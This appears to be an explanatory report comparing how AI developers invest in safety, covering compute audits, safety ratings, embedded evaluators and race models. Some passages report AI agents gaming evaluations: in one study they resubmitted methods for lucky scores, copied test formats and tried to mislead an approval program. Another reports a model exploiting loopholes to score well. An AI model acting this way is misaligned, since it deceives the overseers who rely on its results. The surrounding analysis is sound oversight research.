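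OpenAI has accepted delays too. In August, Constantin reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The lengths of the two companies' delays aren't directly comparable, because postponing the start of pretraining and pausing reinforcement learning affect different stages of development. OpenAI was also responding to a serious incident and might have had to stop anyway to fix its systems, so its delays are weaker evidence of its priorities than they would be if nothing had recently gone wrong.

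Withholding a model that already works is probably the best evidence of this kind, because the company gives up sales it could make immediately. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Anthropic decided not to release its first version of Claude in the summer of 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, so Amodei may have thought he was giving up much less.

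Replying to his critic Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, Amodei gave a more recent example. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, a delay he thinks probably erased much of a lead of several months. Calvin had listed counterexamples, including deals for $500 billion of compute and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before he called for a slower pace.

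That reply explains the timing, but the comparison should still include the spending. A developer that delays one model by six weeks while buying enough compute to train the next one in half the time may not have slowed down much. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's safety decisions had substantial downsides for the company, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

### Which work counts as safety?

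Much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. For example, training a coding agent to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to delete a customer's files, and customers will pay for that. Suppose a company uses 3% of its R&D compute to study how models might deceive people and 5% to make its agents follow instructions. The share it spends on safety is 8% if it counts the work on instructions and 3% if it doesn't.

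*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies slow AI development by moving compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. It therefore counts any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if that work also makes them safer. Under this stricter definition, Anthropic's 6% might be lower, depending on how much of its alignment work also improves Claude's abilities.

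In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count too much as capabilities than too little. The simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but they propose a narrower one so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety and serve customers. They would consider dropping the exemption for narrow safety work if auditors found it too hard to apply.

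This caution makes sense for a limit on capabilities research, because companies would have an incentive to relabel that research as safety. It is less suitable for measuring investment in safety, because work that also improves the product can prevent a lot of harm, and a company is more likely to keep funding it when money is short. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for their purpose but would leave out much safety research.

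The best definition depends on what the figure is for. A measure of how much work goes into reducing risk should include work that also makes money, but a measure of a company's commitment to safety should count only work it wouldn't have done for profit alone. A company could usefully publish both figures, along with a list of its largest projects in each category.

### Auditing compute

Even with an agreed definition, outsiders need a way to check the figures. An auditor has to find out whether the company has classified its reported compute correctly and whether it has reported all of it. Dean and Larsen propose that developers do the following:

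1. **Log every task.** The company records how many hours of chip time each task used, who ran it, when, and on what type of chip. For research tasks, it also keeps the code and data.
2. **Classify the tasks.** The company converts different chips to a common unit. AI systems and people then sort the tasks into categories, and the company estimates how much compute was idle.
3. **Publish the totals.** Every two weeks or so, the company reports how it used its compute, how it made the estimate, and how large the error might be.
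4. **Pay for an outside audit.** An independent auditor checks the report.

The report would also describe about 30 projects the company had classified as something other than capabilities research. The company would pick them at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in this category were mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be only about 45%. Someone would also have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description. The check would be more convincing if the auditor, rather than the company, drew the sample.

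Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of this process could withstand strong pressure to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under such pressure. Anthropic's estimate of its safety share happens to be the same size, which shows how hard a small share would be to verify.

In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a report, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 4% for other R&D, which includes safety research. If an error of 6% means six percentage points of total compute, the true figure for other R&D could be from 0% to 10%. The same error is easier to accept when enforcing a limit on capabilities research, which is the audit's intended purpose. If a company reported using 20% of its compute for capabilities research, the true figure would be at most 26%.

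Dean and Larsen concede that companies could still game the system. A company could do capabilities research on computers that the audit doesn't cover, or classify such research as something else. They worry about these two methods most, because a company could drift into them without anyone explicitly lying. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could hide work from the executives. In a blog version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any of its details.

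To discourage cheating, they suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in their financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability. The risk of being sued wouldn't stop a determined liar, but it would give a chief executive a good reason to check the figures first.

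Today's chips make auditing harder. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even high-end chips such as Nvidia's H100 have no built-in sealed logs, and that anyone with enough control over the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's usage counters. Comparing a company's logs with its chip purchases and electricity bills might expose a hidden data centre, but not a mislabelled experiment. Outside estimates of total compute are also too imprecise to help much. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, 10% to 15% of the world's supply, is much wider than an error of 6%.

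Audits of compute could also help verify delays. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI research is easy to evade if a company has compute that nobody monitors effectively. For example, Anthropic could announce that it had waited 14 days before using a new model to help build that model's successor, but outsiders would need records of what the model had been running to check this.

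Anthropic says it will let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and that they will monitor measures such as its compute shares. Amodei reports that this work has begun. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that developers haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets. Evaluators could test the 6% figure without seeing every secret. They could classify a random sample of the tasks Anthropic ran between 13 and 20 July, without seeing the company's labels, and publish how far their results differed from Anthropic's.

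## What do published ratings of developers measure?

Outsiders can't reliably compare how much developers invest in safety, but several organisations rate their safety practices. These ratings rely mostly on what companies publish, so a low grade can mean poor practice or poor disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of the broadest, ranked Anthropic first out of nine companies, with a C+. Some evaluators have also begun to work inside companies, where they can check claims that outside raters have to take on trust.

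### How the index works

For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and the other four companies didn't.

Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer could decide which mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, each of the four Governance indicators would count for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten Information Sharing indicators for less than 2%.

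| Company | Score | Grade | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
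| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Current Harms covers benchmark results, including the two Stanford benchmarks described earlier, as well as privacy, safety incidents and military use. Existential Safety covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

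Reviewers graded the companies against absolute standards, not against each other, so a company can rank first of the nine and still get a C+. The ranking is a comparative claim, while the grade is closer to a threshold claim. But the threshold applies to a company's practices, so even an A wouldn't show that the risk from its models was below any stated level.

The Future of Life Institute still listed this edition as its current index in early December 2026, so the current grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July or the delays that OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted since.

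### Which gaps survive other weightings?

Someone who cared most about catastrophic risk might not weight the six domains equally. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would stay the top three under any weighting, because each has a higher grade than all six of the other companies in every domain.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also fairly robust. Anthropic leads in every domain except Risk Assessment, where both companies have a C+ but OpenAI's unrounded score is higher. The institute appears to round scores down to the next grade, so a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and OpenAI's lead in this domain must be less than 0.4 points. If the other domains kept equal weights, Risk Assessment would have to count for more than half of the total, instead of a sixth, to put OpenAI first.

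Meta's fourth place depends more on the weights, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta in Current Harms. If that domain counted for half of the total, both would overtake Meta. If it didn't count at all, xAI would catch up with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and all three would score between about 0.6 and 0.8, too close to rank.

The gap between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is too small to be meaningful. Alibaba Cloud's grades are at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain and better in Governance, so Z.ai's lead must come from differences that the letter grades don't show. If one of five reviewers grading a domain raised a company's grade from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.01, which is the whole gap.

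Letter grades and ranks can also make small changes in score look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score fell only from 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to 2.28. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh, but the companies ranked fourth to eighth in the previous edition had been within 0.19 points of each other. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take more seriously. But the editions aren't fully comparable, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

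A stable total can also hide changes in individual domains. Anthropic's score went from 2.67 to 2.66, although its grade rose in four domains and fell in the other two. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from a B to a C+.

### Poor practice or poor disclosure?

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Suppose one company runs ten safety tests and publishes three, while another runs five and publishes them all. A reviewer who sees only the published tests might well give the second company a better grade.

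The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may also raise a company's rating, because it gives reviewers more evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. This edition was the first in which xAI did not answer, and its grade for Information Sharing fell from C to D. Its F in Current Harms has a more substantial basis, since reviewers cited reports that its Grok chatbot had produced sexual images of children on a large scale.

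Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing information. In assessing governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A lack of reports is weak evidence of good conduct, particularly at a company where employees have no safe way to complain.

The index omits some important practices because companies rarely disclose them. The institute gives the example of spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights from theft. A company could greatly improve this protection without its grade changing.

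Ratings that measure only disclosure can also differ, because they cover different information. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating that covers areas such as training data, computing power and the effects of a model after release. In the index's 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked in the middle. The Future of Life Institute asks instead about matters such as system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), incident reports and lobbying, and gives Anthropic a B+.

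The order of companies in the index doesn't reliably predict how their models behave either. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests of AI agents that Gray Swan published in December. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to get a good score in 62.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the best at resisting prompt injection. A company can therefore sell one model that is very safe by one measure and another that is very unsafe by a different measure, so a buyer can't choose a model from the company's grade alone.

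One of the index's own reviewers warned that companies present their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If that's right, much of the gap between a C+ and a D+ could reflect better documents and procedures that haven't yet reduced those risks much.

### Graders who campaign

The Future of Life Institute and several of its reviewers campaign on AI risk, so one objection is that the reviewers may grade companies on whether the companies share their views. David Krueger founded Evitable, a group concerned with AI risk, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which advocates AI regulation. On the institute's page for the index, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous". Two indicators also come close to rewarding agreement. One records whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic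 risks, and the other records whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

The published method answers part of this objection. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest and applied the same search rules to every company. It also publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so critics can look for omissions. Reviewers who were equally harsh on every company would lower the grades without changing the ranking. Without Existential Safety, the domain closest to the campaigners' concerns, the top four companies would score higher but stay in the same order.

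The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether campaigners graded differently from the other reviewers. It could publish the range of grades for each company and domain without naming the reviewers. Readers could then see which gaps between companies are larger than the disagreements among reviewers.

### Rating the frameworks alone

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks, the documents in which a company says which risks it will look for and what it will do about them. Its indicators cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them and sets thresholds, and reduces them, and who is responsible for doing so.

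The Future of Life Institute uses these indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain, but its own reviewers assign the grades. If the two organisations ranked the companies in the same order, their agreement would be fairly weak confirmation of either ranking, because any gap in the shared evidence could mislead both.

Rating frameworks alone also favours companies that have written one. xAI is seventh overall but fifth in this domain, because none of the four companies below it has published a framework. Yet reviewers found no procedure connecting xAI's risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. A detailed promise gives outsiders something to hold a company to, but several developers have already weakened their promises.

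### METR's review of a risk report

A reviewer with access to private evidence can find errors that would go undetected in a public rating. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models pose a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

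Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found several problems with this survey:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The lowest option for whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months was a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 0.1% would have chosen the same answer.
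- **The wording may have influenced employees.** One heading asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- **Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers.** Five employees first chose a higher probability, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant.
- **Anthropic miscounted one answer.** One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought the model met it.

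METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing researchers, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. The public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science, and METR's own tests suggested that it couldn't. But METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was too weak to establish this. A company that reaches the right conclusion from weak evidence may use the same method on a later model and reach the wrong one.

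Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review, but it didn't use it or ask for any redactions. It also let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. OpenAI had similar control in June, when its communications and legal teams had to approve a post by METR (2026) about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

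Companies can also go without an outside review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was entitled to request one for the August report but hadn't. An outside opinion would have been especially useful then, because Anthropic raised its overall risk rating to "low" in that report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model couldn't have prevented incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because they arose earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company that builds it, and the risk depends partly on how well that company monitors it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing a model only after a period of broad internal use. Apollo's argument seems right, although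 Apollo has an interest in it because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator.

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Later that month, six US companies signed the White House Accord, which also calls for outside assessments of their safety practices. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* points out that the accord is voluntary and doesn't appear to go much further than the companies' existing commitments.

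Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the team has company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. The article also describes three levels of evaluator. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without Anthropic's approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level.

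Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is more questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do good work, but it could lose more than METR would by writing a harsh report.

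OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI gives each group only the access its assessment needs. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

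These arrangements can provide very different levels of assurance, depending on what the assessors see and who controls what they publish:

| Assessment | What the assessors see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Public documents and survey answers | The Future of Life Institute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Information for a narrow review | Anthropic has to give permission |
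| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | The report and some private evidence | Anthropic could veto it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Apollo, but OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR, but Anthropic may request redactions in a few narrow categories |

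Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. METR may describe the kind of information that Anthropic removed and say whether it considers the removal justified. These rights help readers tell whether a reviewer found no problem or was unable to disclose what it found.

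Even with the highest level of access, six people can read only a small part of what a company with thousands of AI agents produces, so they have to choose well what to read or sample at random.

METR is probably in the best position to compare OpenAI and Anthropic, because it will work with both. But OpenAI has limited METR's first alignment assessment to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while at Anthropic METR can examine the company's risks, incidents and practices more broadly. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic, that may be partly because it could look in more places.

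## Does more investment in safety produce safer systems?

Extra safety work usually makes a system safer than it would otherwise have been, but a developer that doubles its safety budget won't necessarily release a safer system next year. The next system may be more capable and need far more work. The second million dollars may also achieve less than the first, and a developer with better safeguards may take bigger risks. Most of the research on these effects uses mathematical models, which can show how spending might fail to reduce risk but not how often that happens. Some direct evidence comes from an experiment in which AI agents reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models.

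### How much safety work is needed?

A "safety tax" is the additional cost of developing a dangerous technology safely. Some people expect AI developers to pay it indefinitely, as airlines pay for maintenance. Others hope researchers will solve the problem once, after which safety will cost very little. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) covers both possibilities by letting the required investment vary with the technology's capability.

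The invented figures below show the share of a developer's budget that would keep risk at a fixed level.

| Capability | Ongoing problem | Problem solved once | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Level 2 | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Level 3 | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Level 4 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Suppose a developer raises its safety share from 10% to 20% as its systems move from level 1 to level 2. If the problem is ongoing, the developer now spends twice what it needs. In the other two cases, it spent twice what it needed at level 1 and spends half what it needs at level 2. Its systems have then become less safe even though its safety share has doubled.

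Each acceptable level of risk has its own curve, and a society that tolerates less risk has to invest more in safety at every level of capability. The peak's height, its length and how suddenly it arrives all matter. Developers might get through a short peak by pausing for a few months, but a long one would require them to give up profits for years. Cotton-Barratt thinks the most dangerous period will probably come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, though this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

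### Races between developers

A developer that knows how much safety work it needs may still not do it, because a rival could finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as a race with the following rules:

- There are n teams. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
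- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The parameter μ measures how much a team's skill matters relative to cutting corners. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by being less careful.

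Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, where e is the level of enmity, so its expected gain is εse/μ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because it wins one time in n and its own safety level matters only if it wins. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety.

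The table shows the probability of disaster in the model when e = 1, which means a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

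Additional teams usually increase the risk. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Less enmity always reduces the risk. With five teams, μ = 2 and no information, halving the enmity e reduces the probability of disaster from 60% to 20%.

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a close race is dangerous.

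Later work complicates the result on information. According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, learning about rivals can make states compete more, but it can also make them compete less if they discover that they are far apart. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy might therefore make an uncontrolled race safer but an agreement to slow down less likely to last.

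In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful team that loses adds nothing to safety. That raises the question of whether governments should help careful developers win. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies subsidies in another race model. It finds that subsidising a developer who is much more concerned about safety than its rivals typically makes the world safer than subsidising the rivals, but subsidising one who is only somewhat more concerned often makes the world less safe.

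The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which resources firms use for speed are unavailable for safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources in that model, more of the pool goes to speed.

### When better safety technology makes developers bolder

Risk compensation means taking more risks because an activity has become safer. Anthropic's staff may have done this when they gave Mythos Preview more powers and less supervision because it was so reliable. Competition can strengthen this effect.

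*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that race to deploy a military technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning but carries the highest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. A state that waits may learn more, and a state that fully masters the technology can deploy it without any risk of disaster.

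In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts ahead. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version has a risk above about 20%, both states can settle on waiting, and deploy only the weaker version if the second state catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

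Suppose researchers reduce the most powerful version's risk from 22% to 16%. With the example's other settings unchanged, the overall probability of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because the states stop being cautious. Further improvements reduce it again, to about 5% once the most powerful version is as safe as the weaker one.

Better safety technology can therefore raise total risk. This happens when the rivals aren't yet deploying the most dangerous version and the improvement is large enough to lead them to take more risk but too small to offset it. If they already deploy that version whatever their position in the race, making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues also find that when enmity is low, an improvement has to be more effective to reduce total risk, because low enmity had kept the rivals cautious.

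*Safety Not Guaranteed* identifies another dangerous situation, in which a hostile state is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links falling behind to unsafe choices, based on a simulated race in which people chose between safe and unsafe development.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* calls it highly unlikely that better safety technology would raise total risk in practice. It presents a related model that Trager built with other colleagues, in which total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. The more realistic worry is that developers offset much of the benefit by building more powerful systems.

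Careless developers would offset less of the gain in safety by taking more risk than cautious developers would. If they already build the most powerful systems they can, they can't respond to safety improvements by building more powerful ones, so every improvement reduces risk. Modeling Cooperation also lists a lack of regulation among the conditions that encourage risk compensation, which suggests that safety research and limits on deployment would work better together than separately.

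### Dividing a developer's computing power

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts. At "full speed", 50% of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

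The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, for a developer that has avoided it so far, is

(risk from existing capability + risk from new capability) × e^(−S),

where S is the accumulated safety knowledge. The first kind of risk grows with the time spent at a dangerous level of capability, and the second depends only on how much capability the developer adds. Adding up the monthly risks over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

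Safety research has diminishing returns in this model. Half of the learning at full speed needs no dedicated compute because it comes from systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Doubling this share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan then asks how much a developer could reduce the risk if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Capability research keeps its 50% share in every row below.

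| Policy | Share for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under the last three policies, but safety work achieves more when it is done early because the knowledge gained protects against all the later danger. Compute is also worth less to customers at that point because the models are weaker. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage policy reduces it to 14%. The policy roughly halves the cumulative hazard in both cases.

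Additional sacrifices bring smaller gains. Losing 11.5% of services lowers the 75% by 24 percentage points. Losing 69.1%, six times as much, lowers it to 30% if only customers bear the loss, a further reduction of only 21 points.

#### What the results depend on

None of these percentages is a measurement. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%, also from that example. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumed, the same spending achieves much less.

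Several other assumptions may make the results too optimistic. Gan assumes that safety knowledge doesn't go out of date as models become more capable, that safety work doesn't speed up capability research, and that the danger ends with the takeoff period. When Gan drops the last of these assumptions, the constant increase in the table leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99.25%. Gan also doesn't include a rival that responds to the developer's choices, although rivals are the main source of danger in the race models.

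Shifting compute to safety can even increase the risk in this model. If safety research produces no knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research only prolongs the time spent at dangerous levels of capability. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the delay reduces the risk, because safety knowledge has longer to accumulate. Taking compute from capability research then reduces the risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers, at least for small changes.

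Whether compute for safety work should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much customers lose if capability research is delayed. If they could immediately use all the compute that capability research no longer needed at the end of the takeoff period, they would lose a lot from a delay, so the compute should usually come from customers. But if capability research uses more than about 64% of compute, slowing it is better. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 attribute at most 27% of its compute spending to paying customers. Gan takes this as a reason to move compute from capability research to safety, but the rest of the spending also covers free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

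### What automated researchers achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), of Anthropic and UC Berkeley, tested whether research effort improves the behaviour of real models. They built AI agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time, in small models that anyone can download. The ten included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

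For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents surveyed earlier research. Five others then proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They could see one another's results and improve on them for up to 48 hours.

A separate program scored each method on three to five safety tests. For each test, it measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one test and 25% on another would score √(0.64 × 0.25), or 40%. If a method made no progress on one of the tests, its overall score was zero, so agents had to improve on all of them to succeed. The program also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

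The agents made progress on all ten problems. In each case, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations tested. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests.

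The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each automated winner was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

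Scores rose as the agents tried more methods, and behaviour in the simulated conversations improved along with them, but larger sets of training data didn't improve the scores. In a separate experiment, an agent built from Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, this version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten chosen problems. Still, the result suggests that the amount of data or money a developer uses can be a poor guide to what it achieves.

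Monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents copied the format of a test or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of these attempts became one of the reported methods, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might have succeeded.

The main limitation is that the researchers chose failures that existing tests can measure. They also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research is too hard to judge with such tests, so automated researchers could produce convincing work whose serious errors neither people nor other agents notice. In that case, more investment could increase developers' confidence without making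 their systems safer. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to problems where research is this hard to judge.

### Linking investment to results across developers

The experiment tested particular methods, not whether developers that invest more have safer products. Public investment figures can't be used to determine this, because Anthropic and OpenAI report percentages of different things. Incident reports are also hard to compare, because a company that searches thousands of transcripts for unauthorised actions will find more of them than one that doesn't look. The more careful company could therefore appear more dangerous.

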